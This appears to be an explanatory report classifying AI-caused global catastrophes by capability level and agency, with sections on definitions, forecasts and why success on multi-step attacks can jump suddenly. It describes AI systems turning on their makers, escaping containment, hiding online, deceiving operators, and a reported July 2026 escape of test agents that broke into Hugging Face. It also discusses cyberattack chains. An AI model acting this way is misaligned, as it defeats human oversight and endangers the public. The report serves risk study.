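# Global catastrophes from AI below, at and above human intelligence

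## What counts as a global catastrophe and what the three levels mean

Global catastrophes from artificial intelligence (AI) are hypothetical events in which AI systems, or people using them, destroy human civilisation or the human species. Researchers have described several dozen. Some are accidents that fairly simple software could cause, such as a wrong command to an army of robots. Others involve an AI that outthinks every human institution and takes control of the planet. Some catastrophes are impossible until AI reaches a certain level of ability, so knowing which ones become possible at each level helps in deciding what to guard against first.

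Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (2018), sorted catastrophe scenarios by the power of the AI and by who or what causes the harm. They concluded that different catastrophes dominate at each level and that no single safety measure could cover them all. For instance, methods for restraining a machine far more intelligent than people would probably do little about a narrow program, which depends mainly on the humans who run it.

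### Four outcomes

Suppose an AI system attacks one country's electricity grid and blacks it out for two weeks. If hospitals lose power and some thousands of people die, that is a large disaster but not a global catastrophe. It would be a global catastrophe if the attack wrecked the grids of every continent beyond repair, and famine and disorder followed until nothing remained of industrial society except scattered farming villages. If the villages died out as well, it would be extinction. Disempowerment is a lasting loss of humanity's ability to decide its own future, and it could happen without a blackout. AI systems could run the grid, the companies, the ministries and the armies while people lived comfortably but had no means of taking any decision back from them.

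Evidence that AI could cause a global catastrophe does not by itself show that it could cause extinction, though arguments about AI often move straight from one to the other. Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, ask how an extinction risk starts to cause damage, how it reaches global scale, and how it reaches everyone. The last question is usually the hardest to answer, because some people live on remote islands and in high mountains, where whatever kills a city may never reach them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that anyone who predicts extinction from AI must explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail, and that evidence for one step does not carry over to the rest. For example, proof that an AI can break into power stations would support the first step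 of the blackout scenario, but it would not show that everyone in the villages would die.

People can be disempowered without a disaster. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call people disempowered when they are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". In what they call relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth, and may even grow richer, while their share of influence over the economy shrinks towards zero. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford food and energy even as the economy booms, because AI systems outbid them for land, electricity and raw materials.

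Sienicki and Sienicki reserve the term "disempowerment" for a permanent loss, with no realistic way to reverse it. Handing over a task does not by itself qualify, because a city that lets software time its traffic lights can switch the software off again. The condition is sensible but awkward to apply, since people may learn that a loss is permanent only by trying and failing to reverse it.

### How much harm is enough

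Turchin and Denkenberger count only human extinction or the end of civilisation as a global catastrophe. They explicitly exclude technological unemployment, accidents with self-driving cars, futures of astronomical suffering, and events that damage humanity's long-term potential without ending civilisation.

Most other definitions are looser, some far looser. California's Senate Bill 53 (2025), a law on the developers of the largest AI models, sets the threshold for "catastrophic risk" at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. The two-week blackout would easily qualify if the AI had attacked without meaningful human oversight. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets the threshold at several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global order. *Global Catastrophic Risks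 2016*, by Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, requires "the deaths of approximately a tenth of the world's population", as quoted by Gizmodo, or a comparable impact. A tenth is now more than 800 million people.

The one-tenth rule has two versions. One counts only deaths, while the other, used by Grey and Segerie (2025) in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, counts everyone an event affects. Grey and Segerie list the 1918 influenza among their historical examples, but it would not qualify if only deaths counted, because it killed 50 to 100 million people, or about 3 to 6 per cent of humanity. Their version can also include events that need not kill anyone, such as mass unemployment that destabilises whole economies, a cyberattack that cripples a nation's financial system, or AI surveillance that gives a government control over hundreds of millions of people.

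Definitions of the related term "existential risk" also vary. In Title 6 of the U.S. Code, the federal law on domestic security, it covers only human extinction, while a "global catastrophic risk" need only "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Grey and Segerie's definition of existential risk also includes a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove.

Plenty of ordinary software could do a billion dollars of damage, but very little of it could end civilisation. With a low threshold for "global catastrophe", AI at every level looks catastrophic and the differences between levels disappear. This report therefore uses the term in Turchin and Denkenberger's strict sense from here on, except where a source explicitly uses a weaker one.

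### Narrow, human-level and superhuman AI

A narrow AI can do only one kind of task. A human-level AI can do nearly all the intellectual work that a skilled person can do at a computer. A superhuman AI, or superintelligence, greatly outperforms the best humans in almost all intellectual work, including scientific research and political strategy.

An AI that is below human level in breadth can still be far above it within its own field. Stockfish, a free chess program, beats every living grandmaster but can do nothing else. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, works out in minutes the shape of a molecule that might once have taken a laboratory years, but it cannot write an email.

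How dangerous such a system is depends on the field. No amount of skill at chess would hurt anybody, but Turchin and Denkenberger point out that a narrow AI could also be superhuman at finding security holes in computers, or at writing fraudulent emails that trick people into installing a virus. A program like that could affect a vast number of machines without understanding much about the world or being able to improve itself.

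The middle level is the hardest to define because real systems have uneven abilities. A system can surpass professional mathematicians and still fail at an office routine that a new clerk would learn in a week, so its average ability is a poor measure of what it could cause. It is more useful to ask whether the system has the abilities a particular catastrophe requires, with people and existing machines supplying the rest. Finer scales exist, including Turchin and Denkenberger's own table and the "Levels of AGI" scheme, but uneven abilities are a problem for them too.

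### Capability, autonomy and access

Capability is what a system can do, autonomy is how much it may do without being asked, and access is what it can reach, such as files, money, networks, laboratory equipment or weapons. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against conflating these three conditions, since a limited system can pose a serious control problem once an institution connects it to important decisions.

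A bank might use an AI model that is very good at finding faults in software. At first, an engineer pastes code into a chat window, reads the model's list of faults, and decides what to change. The model is not connected to any other system, and a mistake wastes an hour of the engineer's time. A year later, the bank gives the same model the passwords to its payment servers and standing instructions to repair overnight any faults it finds. An equally bad mistake can now stop a whole country's payments, although the model is no more intelligent than before. The bank could instead have given the model access with little autonomy, by requiring an engineer to approve each repair, or autonomy with little access, by letting it work alone for days inside a sealed copy of the servers.

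The separation is useful but imperfect, because a capable enough system can gain access it was not given. TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards escaped from their test environment and reached the internet. They then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents gained this access by exploiting software flaws previously unknown to the defenders. A sealed environment therefore protects only against systems that lack the skill to break out of it.

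### Where AI stands in December 2026

The strongest systems now surpass the best humans in parts of mathematics and hacking. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is one example, though its abilities are uneven. At launch, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the top tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems. The company's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, also credits the model with helping to solve long-standing open problems. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra found and exploited two unknown flaws in the engine of Google's browser during security tests. OpenAI rated the model "Critical", meaning that it can find unknown vulnerabilities and exploit well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

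It scored much lower on ordinary office work. Business Standard lists 59.3 per cent on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4 per cent on a test of automating multi-step workflows. AI is even less reliable at physical work, where a model has to control a robot. Stronger models have come out since September, but their abilities remain uneven.

A single score can also mislead. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game without instructions. Astra scored 99.9 per cent when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next, but 62.7 per cent under the standard procedure, which wipes that reasoning after every move. People solve practically all of these games, so Astra was at human level or well below it depending on whether the testers let it keep its reasoning.

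The launch also revived an argument over the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI of roughly human level. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left it to users to judge whether Astra met the definition. He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era", as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). This was not a formal declaration. When a reporter asked whether it was, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to the writer M.G. Siegler. Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had dismissed AGI as "a very poorly defined term", according to the Hindustan Times article *GPT-6 Astra*. Fortune (2026) reported that Brockman also said AGI had arrived in bits and pieces, not in the one big moment he had once predicted.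 That description is consistent with the test scores.

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, was unconvinced and told Information Age to expect trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He is probably right, but OpenAI uses a different test. Its charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and a system could fail at a child's puzzle and still meet that definition. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected that the charter's phrase "economically valuable" rests on a value judgement. The definition also requires autonomy, so a very capable system that acts only on request would not qualify, however much harm a person could do with it.

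Forecasters who work with a stricter definition give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate prediction. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the institute's survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026, which defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The panel estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of its members would agree that such a system exists, and the year in which this would happen if it did.

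The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that AGI arrives before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a one-in-four chance of 2039 or earlier. The superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a median year of 2047 on the same assumption. Multiplying the experts' 80 per cent by the 50 per cent chance of arrival by their median year gives, very roughly, a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050.

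The panel may be underestimating the pace of AI progress. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), who presented its earlier forecasts, noted that the great majority fell far short of what the heads of AI laboratories were predicting. In the 2026 survey, the panel also forecast the length of software task, in human expert working time, that an AI could complete with 80 per cent success by the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours. The institute reported that on 8 May, while the survey was still open, the evaluation organisation METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. But progress on software tasks is weak evidence about every non-physical occupation, and the panel's dates for AGI could still prove right.

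Even if they do, 2050 is not an estimate of when AI will become able to cause a catastrophe. A system that could break into any network on Earth but did accounting poorly would not meet the panel's definition. Neither would a system that did everything at six times the cost of human labour, which a government or an army might willingly pay.

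## Classifying catastrophes by how intelligent the AI is

Turchin first sorted AI failures by stage in *A Map* (2015), which he posted on the internet forum LessWrong. The map covers failures that end in human extinction and divides them by whether they happen before the AI starts to improve itself, while it is escaping its makers' control, or after it has taken over the world and begun pursuing its goals. It also includes AI that stops at a late stage because of a technical fault or a philosophical problem it cannot solve. Most of the ideas came from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, two early writers on the dangers of superintelligence, and from two blogs, one of them by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel.

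Sorting by stage makes sense partly because a goal that is harmless in a weak AI can be deadly in a strong one. Turchin's example was an AI that makes paperclips. A thousand paperclips are useful and a trillion are merely pointless, but an AI with the goal of making 10³⁰ would threaten everyone's existence, because at a gram each they would weigh more than 150 Earths.

Turchin and Denkenberger expanded the map into a full classification, which the journal *AI & Society* published in May 2018. They added a second axis for who or what causes the harm, and they took weak systems more seriously. In 2015 Turchin had thought extinction unlikely before an AI begins to improve itself, but he and Denkenberger now found it "especially worrying" that researchers were neglecting viruses built on narrow AI.

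### The rows and columns of the table

The table has three main levels, which Turchin and Denkenberger split into eight smaller ones.

Narrow AI covers the systems of 2018 and the "robotic brains" that the authors expected soon afterwards, such as self-driving cars, military drones and home robots that understand some language. A wrong command to a robotic army is one example of a catastrophe at this level.

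Young AI is more able than most humans but not yet superintelligent. The level begins with human-level AI, followed by the "treacherous turn", Bostrom's term for the moment when an AI turns against its creators. A "jailed AI" has turned but not escaped, and might stage a catastrophe so that its frightened operators let it out to help. A "hidden AI" has escaped onto the internet but is still too weak to take over.

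Mature AI starts with a singleton, which is one AI that controls the Earth, and ends with a "galactic AI" that has spread far into space. The best-known example is the paperclip maximiser, which uses up the planet and its people as raw material.

The columns divide catastrophes by agency, meaning whose action or inaction brings them about.

| Whose agency | Column | What belongs there |
|---|---|---|
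| Humans | Human error | Mistakes by programmers or operators |
| Humans | Human terror | Attacks by hackers, states or doomsday cults |
| Humans | Humans rationally take risks | Gambles for personal gain, such as a company owner putting profit before safety |
| AI | AI's errors and bugs | Faults in an AI that acts for itself |
| AI and humans | Non-aligned AI | An AI whose goals conflict with human values |
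| AI and humans | Wrongly aligned AI | An AI that misinterprets human values |
| AI and humans | AI aligned with malevolent humans | An AI that faithfully serves people who mean harm |
| Many agents | Interaction of agents | Arms races and other cases where individually sensible choices add up to disaster |
| Nobody | Tool AI, oracle AI | Harm from an AI that only assists or answers questions |
| Nobody | AI non-existence | A catastrophe that AI would have prevented |

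The table has eight rows and ten columns, and 26 of its 80 cells contain an example. Twelve of those 26 concern narrow AI. Turchin and Denkenberger do not say whether an empty cell means that no such catastrophe is possible or that nobody has thought of one yet.

They wanted the list to be as complete as possible, arguing that people must write down every plausible hypothesis before they can weigh any of them. They said some risks had become "orphaned" because earlier writers had described them but current researchers ignored them as unfashionable or as belonging to a rival camp. They did not estimate how probable each scenario was. They expected that the list was missing some of the most serious dangers, and they deliberately left out a few items to avoid giving terrorists ideas.

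### Why they chose power and agency

An AI's power tends to grow over time, so a scenario's row suggests how long people have to prepare. Its column suggests whether prevention should focus on scientists, governments, society as a whole or the AI itself.

Suppose a fleet of armed drones attacks a city. If an officer entered the wrong command, the army could prevent a repeat by requiring a second person to confirm every order. If a cult bought the drones and released them deliberately, that rule would not help, and governments would have to control who can obtain such weapons. The drones are equally intelligent in both cases, so only the columns distinguish one case from the other.

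Real accidents are harder to classify. Turchin and Denkenberger accept that most have several causes, but they think that one usually matters most and that prevention should focus on it. Their example is a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. They first blame the safety driver, who was not watching the road, but later conclude that the car needed to be better at recognising pedestrians. Both faults count as human error, which covers programmers as well as operators, so a regulator could not tell from the column alone whether to start with the drivers or the engineers.

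The rows are a reasonable guide to the order of events but not to their dates. Turchin and Denkenberger took their dates from a 2017 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, which put the chance of human-level AI by 2061 at 50%. About a tenth of the researchers expected it as early as 2023. In the table, "robotic brains" could arrive by 2024, and the singleton is dated 2100. Human-level AI did not arrive in 2023, and the robotic brain has arrived only in part, with fluent language models well ahead of dependable household robots. The 2061 date also looks late compared with the 2050 median of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, although the two surveys defined their targets differently.

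A bigger weakness is the row for human-level AI, which has only two entries: robots replace humans, or simulations with no inner experience do. The second is puzzlingly placed in the column for the absence of AI. Turchin and Denkenberger explain that many dangers of human-level AI resemble those of narrow AI, including sophisticated viruses and faster progress in dangerous science. Their chapter on narrow AI also covers human-level AI that cannot improve itself. Their list of stages has "seed AI", a system that has already begun to improve itself, where the table has "human-level AI".

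The row is nearly empty because Turchin and Denkenberger take Yudkowsky and Bostrom's picture of the future as their baseline. In that picture, AI starts to improve itself at about human level and may then pass through the remaining stages of young AI within weeks or years. Turchin and Denkenberger expect the danger to peak during those stages. The row needs few entries if the stage it covers is brief. But AI could stay near human level for decades, either because further progress proves difficult or because governments forbid it. Turchin and Denkenberger allow for both possibilities, and in either case the row would need far more than two scenarios.

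### Catastrophes from the absence of AI

The last column contains disasters in which AI does nothing. Turchin and Denkenberger reason that thousands of people may eventually be able to make dangerous pathogens, and that humanity may be unable to control them all without a very capable AI. If fear of superintelligence delays such a system for decades, people could die in pandemics that it would have stopped. The column also covers an AI that exists but fails to act, such as a superhuman AI that might ignore humanity while preventing people from building another AI to protect themselves.

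The argument is useful because it treats a ban on AI as a choice with risks of its own, but it uses the word "cause" too loosely. If someone releases a virus, that person causes the outbreak, and better vaccines or stricter laboratories might have stopped it just as well as AI. AI can also help people make pathogens, as noted in the table under human terror, so delaying it would lead to more deaths overall only if AI would prevent more deaths than it caused.

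The protector also would not have to be superintelligent in every way. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest a limited system like Goertzel's "AI Nanny", which would watch over the world without developing unlimited intelligence.

### Levels of AGI

Researchers at Google DeepMind have built a different scale, mainly to measure progress towards AGI. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023 and revised in 2025) sets out "Levels of AGI", a grid of performance against generality. Performance starts at Level 0 (no AI). An "Emerging" system is equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system the 90th and an "Exceptional" system the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Above the Emerging level, the comparison is with people who have the relevant skill, so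 a system's English prose is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults.

Generality has two values, narrow and general. Stockfish and AlphaFold therefore count as Superhuman Narrow AI, while the ChatGPT of 2023 was only "Emerging AGI". This improves on Turchin and Denkenberger's rows, which put every narrow system at the bottom however good it is at its task. Two values are still rather few. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of such scales, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to having only two and proposed five levels of generality, from mastery of a single game to the full range of human cognitive tasks.

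Morris and colleagues also link the levels to risks. Below Expert AGI, they expect most harm to come from people misusing AI, by accident or out of malice. Expert AGI brings economic disruption as machines replace workers in one industry after another. Human extinction is mainly a concern with Exceptional AGI and superintelligence, since an AI that outperforms its operators at most tasks might deceive them while pursuing the wrong goal.

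Higher levels of intelligence can also remove risks. They argue that expert AGI would probably reduce some dangers that weaker general systems introduce, such as carrying out a task incorrectly. A mediocre AI in charge of a dam might rely on a broken sensor and open the floodgates, whereas an expert one would detect that the other sensors disagreed. If they are right, some catastrophes have an upper as well as a lower limit on how intelligent the AI that causes them can be.

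The relief would probably be partial. Organisations often keep old software running for years after something better appears. They also tend to trust a reliable system with more important work, so its rare mistakes can do more harm. Turchin and Denkenberger expect errors and bugs to remain a danger up to the galactic stage.

Morris and colleagues classify autonomy separately, on a six-level scale. Greater capability makes more autonomy practical, but people still decide how much to allow.

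| Autonomy level | What the AI does | When it is likely to become practical | Example risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Nothing | Already | Those that exist without AI |
| 1: Tool | Routine parts of a task, under full human control | Competent Narrow AI | Loss of skills; disruption of established industries |
| 2: Consultant | Substantial work, but only on request | Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Excessive trust; radicalisation; targeted manipulation |
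| 3: Collaborator | Shares goals and tasks with a person as an equal | Expert Narrow AI or Competent AGI | Treating AI as human; rapid social change |
| 4: Expert | Leads the work while a person gives guidance | Expert AGI | Mass job losses; widespread ennui |
| 5: Agent | Acts with full autonomy | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence | Misalignment; concentration of power |

Companies have given AI autonomy before reaching Exceptional AGI. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 acted on their own, though even the company's later GPT-6 Astra did poorly at ordinary office workflows. The mismatch with the table is partly a matter of definition, because Morris and colleagues define a Level 5 agent as one that can act as intended without constant oversight and consults a person when it should. People can grant an AI autonomy before it meets that standard, so misalignment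 may become a problem well below the level where the table puts it.

### Can one scale describe an uneven system?

Both schemes are hard to apply to real systems, whose uneven abilities the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "jagged". For instance, an AI may do well in mathematics and coding but fail to recover from a simple error in a long project.

Morris and colleagues rate a general system by the minimum performance it achieves on most tasks. This is a sensible way to decide whether to call a system generally intelligent, but it can hide the abilities that matter for a catastrophe. Astra is skilled at hacking, for instance, but weak results on enough ordinary tasks would keep its overall rating low. Morris and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend that developers publish the full mix of performance levels. They also point out that the order in which an AI gains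 its skills affects safety. An AI that learned chemical engineering before sound ethical reasoning could be dangerous.

The stages of young AI have a similar difficulty. In Turchin and Denkenberger's baseline, an AI first begins to improve itself, then turns against its makers, and then escapes. The agents of July 2026 got out of their test environment without first going through a stage of rapid self-improvement, because the escape required only that they be good enough at breaking into computers. This shows that the events in the table need not happen in the order of its rows. The agents were still not "hidden AI" in Turchin and Denkenberger's sense, which implies an AI that is preparing to take over the world.

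One alternative to a single score is a profile. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to "Levels of AGI" that shares some of its authors, divides intelligence into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, planning and social understanding. Testers would give the same unpublished tasks to an AI and to a large sample of people representing all adults with at least a secondary education, then work out what share of the people the AI beats in each faculty. The 2023 scheme compared AIs with skilled adults, so an AI could be above the human median on the newer test and still fall short of "Competent" on the older one.

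A profile is more informative than a single number, but it does not directly measure danger. Burnell and colleagues say researchers still need to establish how each faculty affects real-world performance. AI systems can also use a strength to make up for a serious weakness, for instance by searching documents because they cannot form lasting memories. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) calls these workarounds "capability contortions". It describes them as brittle and predicts that they will fail on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context. A brittle workaround might still be enough to cause a catastrophe that takes only a few hours.

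The single scale still has some value. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight abilities for several AI systems and found that their profiles had broadly the same shape but differed in overall level. Language and factual knowledge were generally among the strongest abilities, and planning actions and keeping track of objects among the weakest. "More capable" has a fairly clear meaning when comparing systems like these with each other, but a much less clear one when comparing them with a human or a specialised program like AlphaFold.

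The order of the levels also holds when one catastrophe requires every ability that another does, plus more. For example, an AI that can seize the military computers of every nuclear power can also seize those of one. But designing a pathogen and commanding an army of drones require different skills, so AI could become able to do either one first. A scenario's row is therefore best read as a rough estimate of the abilities the scenario requires.

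### Classifications without levels

Other researchers don't use intelligence as an axis. In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, Yampolskiy (2015) classifies dangerous AIs by whether they became dangerous through someone's deliberate act, someone's mistake, interference from the environment, or changes the AI made to itself. Each cause can operate before or after deployment, which gives eight pathways. For example, a hacker could deliberately make a deployed medical AI dangerous by reversing one sign in its goal, so that it tries to maximise cancer cases instead of curing them. If a cosmic ray alters a crucial bit in an AI's memory, the cause is environmental.

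Yampolskiy considers deliberate malice the worst cause, because a malicious designer can build in every other kind of fault too. This is a good argument about how bad such an AI could be, but it does not address how likely a malicious designer is to produce one capable enough to end civilisation.

Turchin and Denkenberger describe Yampolskiy's scheme as similar to theirs but less detailed. The difference is larger than that, because he separates dangers that arise before deployment from those that arise after it, and a chess program and a superintelligence can both be dangerous at either stage. Yampolskiy found this distinction hard to maintain for an AI that keeps rewriting itself. He suggested that for such an AI it might make more sense to separate the time before it exceeds human intelligence from the time after, which is a division by power. His classification by cause has lasted better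 than his classification by timing. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database built from many earlier classifications, used his taxonomy as the starting point for its own sorting by cause.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists four sources of risk that closely resemble Yampolskiy's causes: malicious use, an AI race, organisational failures and rogue AI. It describes these as intentional, structural, accidental and internal, respectively. The main difference is in the environmental cause. Yampolskiy meant things like cosmic rays or a signal from an alien civilisation, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues mean the competition that pushes companies and countries to deploy unsafe systems. Their version is more useful to governments, which can negotiate with their rivals.

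They also propose remedies for each source of risk, such as restricted access to the most dangerous models for malicious use, international coordination for the AI race, and outside audits for organisational failures. Their definition of catastrophe is looser than Turchin and Denkenberger's, as it requires only devastating consequences for vast numbers of people. They note that the AI of 2023 was not yet advanced enough to contribute to every risk they discuss, but their four categories do not show which risks require more advanced AI.

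The most detailed of these schemes is Ze Shen Chin's in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*. It describes a risk along seven dimensions:

- intent: whether anyone means to cause harm
- competency: whether the AI succeeds at something people do not want or fails at something they do
- entity: whether humans, AI or both are responsible
- polarity: whether one agent causes the harm or many do
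- linearity: whether the harm follows a direct path or arises from feedback and cascading failures
- reach: whether it falls on those involved or on outsiders
- order: whether it is a direct effect or a consequence of some earlier effect

Chin applies the dimensions to six risks. A sudden loss of control involves a single competent AI and a direct path to disaster, while a gradual loss of control involves many agents and feedback between them. The distinction is helpful because someone watching for one rogue AI could easily miss a slow change across a whole economy. But Chin admits that the ratings depend heavily on judgement. For gradual loss of control, Chin rates competency as "variable" in the detailed discussion but "competent" in the summary table.

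None of the seven dimensions measures how capable the AI is, but capability matters in some of the paths Chin traces from the source of each risk to the final harm. The path to a biological attack starts with a model that has biological capabilities, the path to a cyberattack with one that can hack, and the path to a sudden loss of control with a superintelligence. The path to environmental damage starts instead with data centres that use a great deal of energy. If that energy comes from coal, the data centres warm the planet regardless of how capable their models are.

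## Why some catastrophes need a minimum of capability

Unlike the warming from data centres, most catastrophe scenarios depend on what the AI can do, and many of them fail below a certain level of ability. The argument for such a minimum is short:

1. A scenario is a chain of steps, and all of them must succeed.
2. Each step requires some ability.
3. People and existing machines can supply some of the abilities.
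4. The AI must supply the rest.
5. If the AI lacks any of the rest, the scenario fails.

A scenario's capability threshold is the least ability an AI needs to cause the catastrophe. The threshold depends on who else takes part. To black out a country's grid, an attacker has to get into the control network, understand how the operators run it, and keep the engineers from restoring power. A gang that includes a former grid engineer might need an AI only for the break-in. Amateurs would need it for all three tasks, and an AI acting alone would also have to pay for its own servers.

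The first premise is the most doubtful, because several chains can lead to the same disaster. The disaster then requires only as much capability as the easiest chain does. Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, calls such chains disjunctive, meaning that any one of them is enough.

Sotala also objects to treating superintelligence as the threshold. A superintelligence is worrying because, by assumption, it has every ability that a takeover requires, but an AI with only those abilities would be just as dangerous. Sotala calls them "crucial capabilities" and suggests social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare as examples. According to the abstract of Sotala's book chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, these capabilities could emerge anywhere between narrow AI and superintelligence. *AI Research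 Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) likewise argues that AI could threaten human existence without reaching human level. Some disasters require no unusual intelligence, since anyone with the authority to launch a nuclear power's missiles can already start a world war.

### Four kinds of threshold

Some abilities are strictly necessary for some catastrophes. An AI that cannot write working code cannot break into a computer by itself, and neither can a million copies of it. This kind of threshold is the easiest to test for, since a developer can give the AI the task. If the AI fails, the result is less reassuring when a person could do the missing step instead.

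The amount of work an attack takes can create a threshold even when some people can already carry it out. Suppose that breaking into a well-protected hospital network takes ten specialists a year, and an AI then lets one person do it over a weekend. The attack is no more harmful than before, but far more people can carry it out. If one person in a million would want to, a thousand capable people will probably include nobody who does, while ten million will include about ten. AI developers' published danger thresholds partly address this kind of change.

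When an AI must overcome defenders, the capability it needs depends on theirs, so the minimum can rise over time. Sotala points out that the biological weapons skill needed for a major disaster depends on how good the world's defences are. The forum wiki entry *Decisive strategic advantage* makes the same point about world domination: a technology that would have been enough in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Similarly, an AI able to break into every network on Earth this year might fail in five years if defenders had used similar systems to repair their software.

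Numbers can also matter more than individual skill. One AI with the ability of an average clerk could hardly threaten a government, but ten million of them working day and night might run one. However, Sienicki and Sienicki warn against simply counting copies. Each copy needs computing power, energy and permission to act, and a large group may coordinate badly. Copies also share weaknesses, so a million of them can make the same mistake at once. This makes them less useful as a workforce, and could itself be a disaster if they were running hospitals or power stations.

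### Why steady progress can look like a sudden jump

Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and the AI succeeds at each one independently with probability *p*. The chance that it succeeds at all ten is *p*¹⁰.

| Success at each step | All ten steps, one try each | All ten steps, up to three tries each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 26% |
| 0.8 | 11% | 92% |
| 0.9 | 35% | 99% |
| 0.99 | 90% | almost 100% |

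With one try at each step, raising the chance of success per step from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the overall chance by 55 percentage points, more than the earlier improvement from 0.5 to 0.9 did. Anyone who counted only completed attacks might therefore see almost nothing for years and then a rapid series of successes, even though performance on each step had improved steadily.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) applies the same reasoning to the length of task an AI can finish. If the AI gets each step right with probability *p*, it has an even chance of finishing a task of ln 0.5 / ln *p* steps. That is about 7 steps when *p* is 0.9, 69 when it is 0.99 and 693 when it is 0.999, so a seemingly trivial gain in accuracy can let the AI finish a task ten times as long.

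In real chains, some steps are harder than others. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated network. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 3 of 10, with both averaging around 22 steps. If every step were equally hard, those results would imply a success rate of about 95 or 96 per cent per step, and raising it to 99.7 per cent would be enough to finish nine attempts in ten. But at 95 or 96 per cent, the models would have averaged only 16 to 18 steps before their first failure. They got further than that, so a few hard steps late in the chain probably stopped most of the failed attempts. The simulation also had no active defenders, who would have made many of the steps harder.

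One hard step can make a whole task likely to fail. If an AI has a 99 per cent chance of success at each of nine steps and a 10 per cent chance at the tenth, its overall chance is about 9 per cent. Perfecting the first nine steps would raise that only to 10 per cent. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports this kind of unevenness between tests. Average success on its end-to-end attack scenarios rose from 27 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 59 per cent with GPT-6 Astra. But on a separate test with real software and hardware, neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category.

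The steps may not be independent either. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that the average accuracy of AI agents fell from 0.58 per step in the first third of a long task to 0.44 in the last third, and that they rarely recovered from an error. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) also found that reliability falls faster with length than independent errors would predict. It attributes this to correlation between errors and gives a formula in which correlation makes failure exponentially more likely. The measurements are more convincing than the formula, which eventually gives a probability above 1. Correlation can also make success more likely. If ten steps each succeed half the time but always succeed or fail together, the whole chain succeeds half the time, compared with about once in a thousand if the steps were independent.

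Retries usually lower the threshold. As the table shows, an AI that succeeds at each step only half the time can complete the whole chain in about a quarter of its attempts if it gets three tries at each step. If it had to restart the chain after every failure, it would need about 710 attempts for an even chance of one success. An AI can easily retry when it is looking for flaws in a copy of a program on its own computer. But in a live attack, a failure may alert the defenders, and someone who fails at a coup rarely gets another chance.

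How sharp the jump is also depends on whether different abilities improve together. In the comments on *The Bullseye Framework*, a forum post arguing against AI doom, one reader expected that they would, because GPT-4 was better than GPT-3 at almost everything. Another replied that human abilities are correlated too, yet practically nobody outperforms 99.9 per cent of workers in every field. Both points are sound, since a general improvement can help with many steps at once, but one missing ability can still delay a scenario for years.

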